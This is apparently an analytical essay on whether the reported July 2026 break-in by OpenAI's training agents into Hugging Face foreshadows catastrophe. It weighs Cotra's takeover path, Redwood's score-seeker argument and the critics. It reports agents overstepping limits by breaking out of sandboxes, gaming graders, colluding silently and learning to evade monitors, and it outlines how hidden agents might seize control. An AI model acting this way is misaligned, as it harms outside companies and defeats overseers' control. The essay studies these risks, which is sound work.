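Another way to predict whether the behaviour will persist is to identify its cause and ask whether that cause will still be present. The leading candidate is training that rewards success by any route. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent in training whose task, which had nothing to do with hacking, was to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gained full control of the computer and changed the time,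 and it received a reward for doing so.

The July agents then did something similar in a test, where their actions no longer affected their training. On the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Cotra why the agents still cared about their scores. She replied that a model which tried hard only in training would be useless, so a company would discard it and train another. Developers therefore select models whose effort carries over to new settings. She added that training can't have rewarded the whole plan, since no agent had attacked Hugging Face in training. The agents seem to have combined habits rewarded in training with a general ability to plan. This is good evidence that such behaviour can carry over from training to an unfamiliar situation, at least within one model.

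There is also a little evidence about a second model. Cotra's investigation ended on 13 July, but she understood from OpenAI's report that the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model, found the earlier agents' messages and built on their work. Patel thought many of these later agents belonged to the newer Astra generation. If so, the behaviour appeared in a successor within days. But the two cases aren't independent, because the later agents could read the earlier agents' notes.

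Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why greater capability might not remove a fault of this kind. They distinguish an agent that becomes incompetent in a new situation from one that competently pursues the wrong goal there. Suppose an agent plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring those results. Better predictions will make it more competent, but if the scoring is wrong, they will help it reach the wrong goal. The paper is mostly a conceptual argument about systems far more capable than those of its time, so it gives a reason to expect the fault to persist but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

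A forecast based on the cause of a behaviour fails if developers change that cause. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If agents cheat mainly because training rewards success by any route, agents trained with these graders should cheat less on impossible tasks, including kinds absent from their training. OpenAI could test this prediction on its next models. A trend line can't be tested this way, since it doesn't predict what will happen when training changes.

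### Larger systems that differ in kind

When a system grows, its earlier behaviour can be a poor guide to its later behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the study in which larger networks stopped the car at the motorway entrance, argued this in *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 essay series. He took the phrase "more is different" from the physicist Philip Anderson. A small amount of uranium does nothing remarkable, but enough packed together produces a nuclear reaction. A road that carries 10,000 cars easily may jam with 20,000. Steinhardt expected machine learning to produce more such changes, and recommended supplementing trends with thought experiments about how an ideal optimiser would behave.

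Language models have already gained some abilities abruptly. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites answering questions in Farsi and doing complex arithmetic. It concludes that nobody can safely infer from one model's abilities what a larger version will be able to do, so safety rules based on testing for particular abilities are not enough.

This objection to premise 5 doesn't make the future look safer. If larger agents may differ in kind, they may lack today's faults, but they may also have new ones. A critic who uses the objection to dismiss the July intrusion can't also cite the good behaviour of today's chatbots as evidence that later agents will be safe.

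Steinhardt also argued in the same series that experimental findings often generalise surprisingly far, even across abrupt changes. For example, physicists could estimate how much uranium a chain reaction needs by measuring, in small samples, how often a neutron splits an atom and how many new neutrons come out. Nobody could have discovered the chain reaction by watching small lumps and extending the trend. For agents, a likely cause of the behaviour seen in tests is that training rewards success by any route, but nobody has measured this precisely enough to calculate what a much more capable agent would do.

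### Tests that are unsafe or uninformative

A more capable agent may also be harder to test. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science, about agents that plan over long periods. They argued that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the opportunity. A test that gives it a real opportunity may cause a disaster, but if the opportunity isn't real, a sufficiently capable agent may notice this and behave well until it has a real one. They concluded that tests are unlikely to uncover the danger, and that governments should not let developers build such agents above some level of capability.

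An agent doesn't need to be very intelligent to behave differently in a test. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which simulated organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them. The organisms stopped an unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. Language models can already distinguish test conversations from real ones quite well when asked to.

The July test supports half of the dilemma. It was unsafe, even though OpenAI thought it had sealed the test off from the outside world. But it was also very informative, because the agents knew they were being tested and still misbehaved, writing openly about what they were doing. An agent that behaved well to gain an opportunity later would have followed the rules in the test and hidden its intentions.

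Cotra doubts that tests will stay this informative. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she said that the agents concentrated on an automated grader because they had read about one. If they had read that people check the transcripts, she thinks they would probably have started an equally ambitious project to fool people. The same models give users relationship advice, so they know a lot about how people think. This is speculation, but it means that the agents' lack of interest in July in deceiving people is weak evidence about other tests.

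The dilemma is least convincing as an all-or-nothing claim. Developers can give an agent a fake opportunity that it takes for a real one, study weaker agents with the same training, or look for signs of concealment in a model's internal workings. Each method may fail if an agent is capable enough, but nobody knows how capable it would have to be, and a ban would have to set a limit without knowing this. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) repeats the worry about testing and would base the limit on how much an agent does on its own.

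### How much the set-up explains

Many critics think that the July intrusion is better evidence about the test than about AI agents. OpenAI had given a very persistent research model hacking exercises, some of them impossible, with most of its safeguards off. A customer's agent works under very different conditions. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported warnings from security experts, then added the caveat that researchers had "purposefully turned off safety guardrails".

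The security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames the design of the test environment, in which every agent could reach the same internal service. Engineers have known about this kind of mistake for decades, and browser makers plan for attackers eventually breaking out of any isolated area. Horatau is right that a better design would probably have contained the agents, but poor isolation doesn't explain why they tried to get out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

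The best evidence for the critics comes from OpenAI. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its assignment while working on ExploitGym. It found that this rate could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of an OpenAI product. One passage in its technical report attributes the drop to ChatGPT's settings, while another attributes it to those of Codex, its coding product, and calls the experiments preliminary.

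OpenAI gives the ratio but not the rates. A million such tasks would still lead to 5,000 compromises if the rate fell from 50% to 0.5%, but only 100 if it fell from 1% to 0.01%. Customers seldom ask for anything like ExploitGym, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower than either, but nobody can calculate it from the ratio.

The 100-fold drop shows that the July behaviour was not a fixed trait of the model, so multiplying the July rate by the number of ChatGPT users will give an estimate that is far too high. But the model was the same in both conditions, and only the written instructions and the surrounding software differed. OpenAI admits that its research work often runs without the safeguards it uses in products. The finding is therefore reassuring about ChatGPT and Codex, but much less so about what happens inside AI companies, where the most capable models run first.

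How far the July results apply elsewhere also depends on which part of the set-up mattered. If the hacking theme made the agents more inclined to hack, agents doing accounts should be much safer. When Patel raised this possibility, Cotra replied that the investigators had found no particular evidence for it. It seemed to her to matter much more that the tasks were impossible. By her account of OpenAI's post, an agent also broke out and cheated on a biology task that lacked a tool it needed. The agent that changed the time on its post is a similar case.

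Cotra's reply is plausible but less well supported than it may seem. Tasks that no model had ever solved dominated the agents' message board, which is strong evidence that impossibility mattered within the test. But every task in the test involved hacking, so this can't show what the hacking theme contributed. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same model both possible and impossible tasks, with and without hacking. They have a lot of data on the hacking tasks but only a few anecdotes about other kinds. Cotra accepted that the theme might matter. Because the tasks involved real software, the agents had a reason to look for clues online, which led them to the message board.

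The investigators could not run the experiment because OpenAI had shut down the main model and nobody was allowed to use it. Cotra thought this was a mistake because researchers could have learned a great deal by studying the model under tighter security. Other companies could still run the four-way comparison on their own models, though a different result might only reflect differences between the models.

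The set-up objection applies more strongly to some earlier experiments. In one, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, then let it discover that its developers wanted something different. When the model disabled an oversight mechanism, it was arguably doing as it was told. In Palisade's chess experiment, the behaviour was most common when researchers told agents that they could not win by normal play. Telling agents simply to win also leaves some doubt about whether they are allowed to change the board. The objection is weaker against ExploitGym, because its instructions restricted agents to one specified flaw.

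### Human words for machine behaviour

Some critics do not dispute what the agents did but object to words such as "rogue" and "swarm", which suggest human motives. The most developed version of this objection, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), predates the 2026 incidents. In it, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, who all worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

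The ape research looked promising at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He had hoped to show that Nim could use language, but he found that the trainers were prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, all repeated demands for an orange. The evidence fitted the simpler explanation that Nim kept making signs until he got what he wanted.

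Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in research on scheming. It attracts excited publicity, is open to researchers' bias, and relies on striking anecdotes without proper control conditions. They also think it lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming and what more ordinary explanations might account for the results. They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

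After the July intrusion, others objected to the language for a more political reason. In Techdirt, Glyn Moody called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for headlines but hides important issues, although he was worried about the incidents themselves. The mathematician Ann Dooms, writing for the Brussels university VUB, argued that talk of AI civilisations shields OpenAI from scrutiny and even wins it admiration. She wrote that the agents had no malicious intentions and were operating in an environment with security holes, under a scoring system that failed to detect and penalise what they did.

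Dooms is right that the word "rogue" moves attention from the company to its product. But her explanation supports premise 5. If agents break into systems because developers score agents on their results and miss side effects, later agents will do so too unless developers improve the scoring. Dooms also expects that the worst accident is still to come.

The words that imply motives can mostly be replaced without losing the argument. Agents told to use one specified flaw ran commands on another company's servers. After OpenAI closed their route to the internet, agents found another. They already had answers that would have earned full marks, but they carried on for days. None of these statements mentions a motive, yet together they describe a goal in the modest sense of an outcome that behaviour is organised around.

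They also make it less likely that the agents tried things at random until something worked, as Nim seems to have done. An agent doing that would have submitted the first correct answer it found. These agents ran experiments on how the grader worked and used the results to design better ones. Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about missing controls still applies, though. Nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without a message board, or with a truthful description of the grader. Agents who learned that the grader checked only the answer should have submitted at once if their behaviour was aimed at satisfying it, but carried on if they had simply acquired a habit of probing computer systems.

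Cotra defended describing agents as having goals by citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it is reasonable to describe something as having intentions if this helps predict what it does. People say that Microsoft wants something without thinking that the company has feelings. She also warned against assuming that agents want the same kinds of things as people, and compared them in this respect to ants and bees.

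Comparing agents to humans can make them look too safe as well as too sinister. Patel admitted he had once thought a conspiracy of AI agents would collapse as soon as one of them reported it, as a conspiracy among a thousand human employees well might. None of the agents reported anything. They were copies of a very small number of models working under similar instructions, so whatever kept one silent probably kept the others silent too.

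### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers also need to know how far good behaviour carries over beyond the situations in which a model learned it. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Giving advice is quite different from facing the temptation oneself, so the training affected behaviour well outside the situations it covered. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why.

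In the same study, when Anthropic trained models directly on cases like those in the test, their test scores improved but their behaviour in separate audits did not. A model could therefore score well either because its behaviour had improved in general or because it had practised for the test, and a customer who saw only the scores couldn't tell which.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Earlier results showed that some methods carry over in some tests, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that such successes are not yet routine, even at a company whose models had some of the lowest cheating rates in earlier studies.

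One possible reason persistence carries over more reliably than restraint is that agents get much more varied practice at it. Almost every task rewards an agent for finishing, but only some give it a chance to finish by forbidden means and penalise it for doing so. If this is right, developers could make restraint carry over more reliably by putting temptations into many kinds of training tasks and rewarding agents for resisting them. This is only a hypothesis, and *Teaching Claude Why* had success with advice and stories, which suggests that practice isn't the only way to teach restraint.

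A few of the July agents refused to join the intrusion, though they ran on the same models as those that took part. Whatever OpenAI had taught these models about unauthorised access therefore had some effect, even in a situation OpenAI had not foreseen. But the training worked too rarely to prevent the attack, and one agent's refusal did not stop the others.

How developers correct bad behaviour also affects how far a later clean test can be trusted. Cotra gave the example of a company that uses a monitor to find training runs in which agents cheated, deletes those runs and continues training on the rest. Suppose 100 successful runs involve cheating and the monitor catches 90. Training then rewards the cheating in the other ten. If the company tests the finished model with the same monitor, it may see almost no cheating, partly because the model has learned the kinds that the monitor can't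 detect. Cotra would rather have companies repair the tasks that reward cheating, and perhaps restart training from a point before the cheating began. That costs far more than deleting 90 runs, and a company in a hurry will be tempted just to delete them, especially since its test results would look just as good.

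## From an unforeseen action to a catastrophe

A company whose agents have learned to hide their cheating may never be harmed much by it. Premise 6 is that agents' actions can be large enough, and hard enough to reverse, to be catastrophic. The July intrusion did only limited damage before Hugging Face contained it. A catastrophe would take several more steps, and one of the intrusion's investigators has described what they might be.

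### Cotra's path to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra published *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* in the last week of August 2026 and expanded its argument on 30 August. She compared the intrusion with the typical reward hack publicly known six months earlier, in which a single agent edited the tests its code had to pass or opened an answer file. In July, over a thousand agents worked together on cheating projects that outlasted any one of them. Compared with those earlier hacks, she wrote, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to AI seizing complete control. In the takeover she has in mind, agents first gain control of the AI company that runs them.

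In the table, "observed" means a step has happened, "projected" means Cotra extrapolates it from a trend already under way, and "assumed" means her argument needs the step but no trend supports that step.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents go from cheating alone to cheating in a large group | Observed |
| Another jump of this size leads agents to try hard to stay hidden inside the company | Assumed |
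| Agents become capable of staying hidden there | Projected, for about the end of February 2027 |
| They draw later, more capable models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring | Projected |
| The company hands over more work, until the group controls the development of new AI systems | Projected, assuming that nobody notices |
| Governments and militaries depend on these systems, and the group seizes power | Assumed |

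The forecast in the third row is the easiest to check. Cotra expects that the most advanced agents will "likely be capable" of setting up a lasting, hidden presence within six months of her post. This is a claim about what agents could do if they tried, so a lack of reported incidents in spring 2027 would not refute it. Somebody would have to test whether agents can stay hidden from a company's own security staff. She gives no date for a takeover.

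Cotra's 50% figure isn't measured on a defined scale. She names four things that grew between the earlier hacks and the intrusion: the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition and length of their projects, and their deceptiveness. She doesn't explain how to combine them, or how much of each a takeover would need. The number of agents also depended on OpenAI, which had started tens of thousands of them. Because she compares typical earlier cases with the worst known later one, the jump looks larger than the change in typical behaviour. Her figure is best read as the impression of someone who had studied the transcripts and found the incident far more severe than she expected.

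Dwarkesh Patel thinks that agents at OpenAI may already have been in a position to begin. His argument, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, starts from the fact that agents controlled a research cluster by 19 July, after the period METR had examined. Patel wrote that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up hidden copies of themselves or copied out their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He doubts that they did, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". That reason is weak, since agents that had hidden successfully might cause no visible damage for months. A better reason for doubt is that the July agents were preoccupied with a test and made little effort to hide from people.

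In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander cites a useful distinction by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond between AIs that merely misbehave and AIs that are truly rogue, meaning they have escaped their servers and are acting to evade human control. The July agents misbehaved badly, but nobody has shown that they went rogue in this sense.

### Agents without a long-term plan

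In Cotra's path, agents come to want a lasting presence. In July, Redwood Research published a blog post on whether agents without that ambition could threaten humanity's survival.

The post contrasts two kinds of misaligned AI. A *schemer* hides its real aims during development because it wants something in the long run. A *score-seeker* tries to get a high score from whatever is grading its current actions, regardless of instructions, side effects or later consequences. According to the post, OpenAI's agents looked more like score-seekers, though little information was public. The post describes score-seeking as less frightening than scheming, as some commentators had, but argues that those commentators were too optimistic about where it leads.

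The nearer danger in the post is indirect and wouldn't require an agent to break into anything. AI companies expect to rely heavily on AI systems for safety research as development speeds up. A score-seeking system would produce research that satisfies its grader, and could create a "Potemkin village" of false successes. People might then approve much stronger systems because of safety work that nobody had really done.

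The post also argues that score-seeking agents pose a direct danger, because a capable enough agent's most reliable way to get a high score will eventually be to take away people's power to give it a low one. This conclusion holds only if developers keep making such agents more capable and the world's defences are about as weak against them as OpenAI's and Hugging Face's were in July. Monitoring would also have to fail, either because AI monitors collude with the agents they watch or because the attacks become too subtle for people to recognise.

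It isn't obvious why a score-seeker would need to disempower humanity. It seeks a high score on its current task, and most tasks end within hours or days. Disempowering humanity would have to be the surest way to raise that score, when the agent could usually get the same result by cheating in much smaller ways. In July, the agents could have passed by submitting answers they already had. The argument is stronger for an agent whose task lasts for months, or one that, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, keeps trying to become a little more certain of success.

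Redwood worried less about score-seekers than about schemers, partly because score-seekers seem less likely to collude and don't care much about being caught afterwards, so people should get more warnings. METR's findings a month later weaken the first reason. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, which a pure score-seeker would not do, and no agent reported the group. Whether the same models would cover for each other as monitors is unknown. Redwood also warned that the misbehaviour may become harder to see, because developers who train away only the cheating they notice will be left with the kinds that are hardest to detect.

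One reader commented on the post that the chain from score-seeking to takeover was "a coherent threat model" but that the intrusion had not established it. The reader was more concerned about ordinary work, and cited OpenAI's account of an agent on a harmless optimisation task. The agent was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and posted them publicly. This is further evidence that agents can overreach outside hacking tests, though not that overreach grows into a takeover.

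### Multiplying the steps

The chances of successive steps multiply, as they do for the six premises. If each of five steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. At 90% each, the chance is 59%. People who put each step at 90% therefore reach an estimate almost twenty times as high as people who put each at 50%.

The 3% will be wrong if somebody estimates each step separately and ignores what the steps have in common. Suppose there is an even chance that oversight at AI companies is poor throughout, in which case each step has a 90% chance, and an even chance that it is good throughout, in which case each has a 10% chance. Taken singly, every step has a 50% chance. But the chance of the whole chain is

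0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 30%

or more than nine times the simple product. Cotra's steps have this sort of common cause. Weak monitoring would help agents to hide, to draw in later models and to take over more of the company's work, so those steps would tend to succeed or fail together.

The number of attempts also matters. At 3% per attempt, 20 independent attempts give a 47% chance of at least one success. But attempts can also share causes. In the oversight example, at least one of 20 attempts will almost certainly succeed if oversight is poor, and almost certainly none will if it is good. The overall chance of a success is therefore about 50%, and more attempts hardly raise it. Overseers may also learn from failed attempts, making later ones less likely to succeed.

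The estimate also depends on how many steps a forecaster divides the story into. If each of the original five steps is split in two and all ten get 50%, the estimate falls to 0.1%. Each half-step should instead get about 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5. A step that has already happened should count as certain. After July, a forecaster who still gives a 50% chance to agents cooperating without permission wrongly halves the final estimate.

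### The case for AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive slowly enough for people to stay in control. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it, and that keeping control of it requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

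They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think people have power because of their tools, which now include AI. By this reasoning, an agent that writes brilliant plans still has no budget, staff or legal authority unless somebody provides them.

They also argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had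 already made. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Even where safety matters less, organisations change slowly. Electric power had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because factories had to be rebuilt around it.

The third part is layered defence. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium, which governments can control. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. Keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands therefore relies on one barrier that will keep failing. They prefer to spread defences across society, so that an attack that gets past one may still fail at another.

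In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same is true of agents that break into computer systems. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers without anyone at Hugging Face deciding to use them. Slow adoption limits how much power people give AI systems, but it does little to limit what agents can gain without permission.

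Slow adoption also gives little protection at the start of Cotra's path, because AI companies adopt AI faster than anyone else. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The argument from slow adoption is much stronger against Cotra's last step. If armies and ministries take many years to hand over important decisions, people have that long to discover that something is wrong with the systems they are adopting.

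Narayanan and Kapoor have not dismissed the events of 2026. In their 13,000-word September essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they offer "a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities" and observe that the safety community has largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that their framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He was still defending the framework in October, in the Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

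*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that adoption may be slow, but objects that this is a fact about institutions and reveals little about AI itself. It also argues that intelligence is necessary for power, though not sufficient. The most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and an AI system could hire people too.

The reply also disputes the idea that people working with AI will always do at least as well as AI alone. Kasparov made a similar claim about human-machine teams in chess after losing to Deep Blue, and until about 2013 a strong player could still improve on a program's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example but attribute it to the machine's speed. They think people in many other fields already perform close to the limit that chance allows. The reply's counterexample is protein structure prediction, where accuracy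 had stalled at around 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is good evidence against the claim about limits, but it is less relevant to gaining power, which often depends on other people's agreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because the true risk might be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until more observations settled the matter. According to the reply, AI is more like nuclear war, where no amount of observation will settle the odds in advance. The observation from the July intrusion was that agents will break into an outside company to pass a test, at least under some conditions, but this didn't settle whether the risk of a takeover is above zero.

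### What a mild first case shows

The economist Tyler Cowen found the limited damage in July reassuring, according to Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* in Astral Codex Ten. Alexander replied with three comparisons: a patient's first symptom of cancer may be a slight cough, the first bomb at Pearl Harbor might have hit an empty part of a ship, and a hurricane may begin with light rain. In each case the person has learned that the danger is real, and the mild start is little evidence of what follows, because cancers and hurricanes get worse and an air raid drops many bombs.

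The comparisons are persuasive because people know from long experience how cancers, storms and air raids develop. Nobody has that experience with AI agents, and Alexander and Cowen disagree about whether the harm will grow. Alexander answers that AI keeps improving and that everyone knows how much damage hacking can do. Those points support a forecast of more serious break-ins, but they don't by themselves support a forecast of human disempowerment.

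One mild incident is only weak evidence that later ones will be mild. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that incidents of this kind will stay minor or will eventually become catastrophic. Suppose also that the first incident is certain to be mild if they will stay minor, and 80% likely to be mild if they will become catastrophic. After one mild incident, the chance that they will become catastrophic falls only from 50% to 0.8/1.8, or 44%. After ten it would be about 10%, but only if each involved more capable agents and so gave the danger a new chance to appear. Ten mild incidents with the same model in the same month would provide little more evidence than one.

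Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned against the opposite mistake of concluding from the intrusion that current alignment methods don't work, as many people he knew had done. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied those methods to some of the models involved, in which case the incident could not show that the methods fail. He worried that people concerned about misalignment would claim too much and look foolish when more evidence came out. Alexander thought the reminder was useful but pointed out that Shlegeris was guessing about the training.

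### An ordinary security failure

Many security specialists saw the July incident as a familiar kind of accident with an unusual cause. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the agents' techniques as mundane and, like Horatau, blames the escape on poor containment. The novelty was that an agent had put the whole attack together unsupervised. The article draws mostly old lessons, such as isolating anything that runs untrusted code and giving each account as little access as possible. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, goes further in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident and, like Dooms, that talk of autonomous models shields OpenAI.

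METR's investigation has corroborated OpenAI's announcement, which SANS had also advised readers to treat as marketing until somebody corroborated it. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton had already called the marketing theory ridiculous, because the company had lost control of its models, harmed a partner and failed to notice for days.

The writer Cal Newport combines this view with doubt about premise 4. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, from September 2026, he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He regards as old futurism the hope that AI systems will work out how to do it themselves. Newport still calls OpenAI's experiment negligent, and compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one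 will go long enough without crashing to win a contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

Newport may be right about superintelligence, but Cotra's early steps require only agents that can hide in a company's computers. Her forecast that these will exist by February could come true even if language models eventually reach a ceiling. One of Newport's readers argued similarly that large groups of fast agents could do immense harm to banking or communications without being superintelligent. Such a disaster would be more limited than a takeover, but it would be enough for premise 6 as stated here.

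An accident with an ordinary cause can still do great damage. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complex systems will produce "normal accidents" even under flawless management, so he thought society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies his idea to the events of July and concludes, more hopefully, that small accidents teach people how to prevent large ones.

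The article's example is the Morris worm of 1988. A student released a program meant to measure the size of the internet, but a mistake in the code made it spread out of control. It stopped about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Within five weeks, officials announced the first Computer Emergency Response Team, with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005, because people in different organisations and countries first had to learn to trust each other. The article admits that there won't be that much time with AI. Its advice also depends on the early accidents being small and visible. If Cotra is right that later agents could hide better, people may not get a series of small accidents to learn from.

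### Attackers and defenders

Defenders can use AI as well, but whether they gain as much as attackers depends on the field. Chan and colleagues expect that in cybersecurity, attackers and defenders could both move at the speed of AI systems and so keep pace with each other. Biology is less favourable to defenders. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. An agent that helped cause an epidemic would therefore do damage faster than equally capable agents could help contain it.

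Even in computing, Hugging Face did not have the same tools as its attackers. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. SANS recommends that security teams test this before an emergency. Alexander points out that GLM 5.2 only examined the records afterwards and did not identify the culprit, though some retellings had it fighting off the attack.

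Attackers can also check their agents' work more easily than defenders can, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. A defender's agent produces a report, and somebody has to check whether it is right. Ryan Greenblatt told Fortune that the AI analysis in the July investigation was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. A defender who has to check every AI-written report gains less speed from AI than an attacker who doesn't.

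Defenders have a head start if companies give them the strongest models first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave large technology companies access to its Mythos model so they could find weaknesses in their own software. A reader of Redwood's post cited an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading downloadable models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skill. Defenders have that long to make repairs before attackers can run comparable models outside any company's control. A large cloud provider can fix a lot in four months, but a small hospital may still be using software from years ago.

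This kind of head start does not help against agents inside the company that built them, because these potential attackers run on the newest model and the monitors may be copies of it.

### Less time to adapt

All of these defences need time, and automated AI research could leave less of it. Chan and colleagues, a group of more than 20 that includes university researchers and senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describe a loop in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. If the systems matched human experts at about today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

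Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, which the paper calls r. If r is below 1, discoveries get harder faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress slows. If r is 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. The central estimates from three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

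Chan and colleagues stress that these estimates rest on limited data. Experiments need computing power, which can't grow as quickly as a workforce made of software. Large training runs can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from AI had not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

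Suppose a dangerous capability is three years away at today's pace, and the defence against it takes two years to build. The defence will be ready a year early. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, the danger arrives in under four months, and the defence is 20 months late. Even if AI halves the time it takes to build the defence, the defence is still more than eight months late. A software defence might speed up as much as the danger does, but one that needs factories, trained staff or new laws probably won't.

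Automated research would also make Cotra's middle steps easier. Fewer people would work on each new model, and they could lose the skills to notice problems. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems might "poison" the development of their successors, which is close to what Cotra describes. But agents would have to influence a successor's training without hurting its performance, because the company would probably investigate or discard a model that performed badly.

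Narayanan doubts that automation will bring a sudden change. Commenting on a chart in which Anthropic tracked how much of its research AI does, he argued that handing tasks to AI is a long way from automating the whole process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are much better off. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, and thinks this human bottleneck lets them stay in control.

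Narayanan makes an exception for "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors in a closed loop without people. He thinks control could break down in such a loop, and that it would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they oversee it. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI systems that a company uses only internally or don't specify which measurements it must report, so a company could come close to a closed loop without outsiders knowing.
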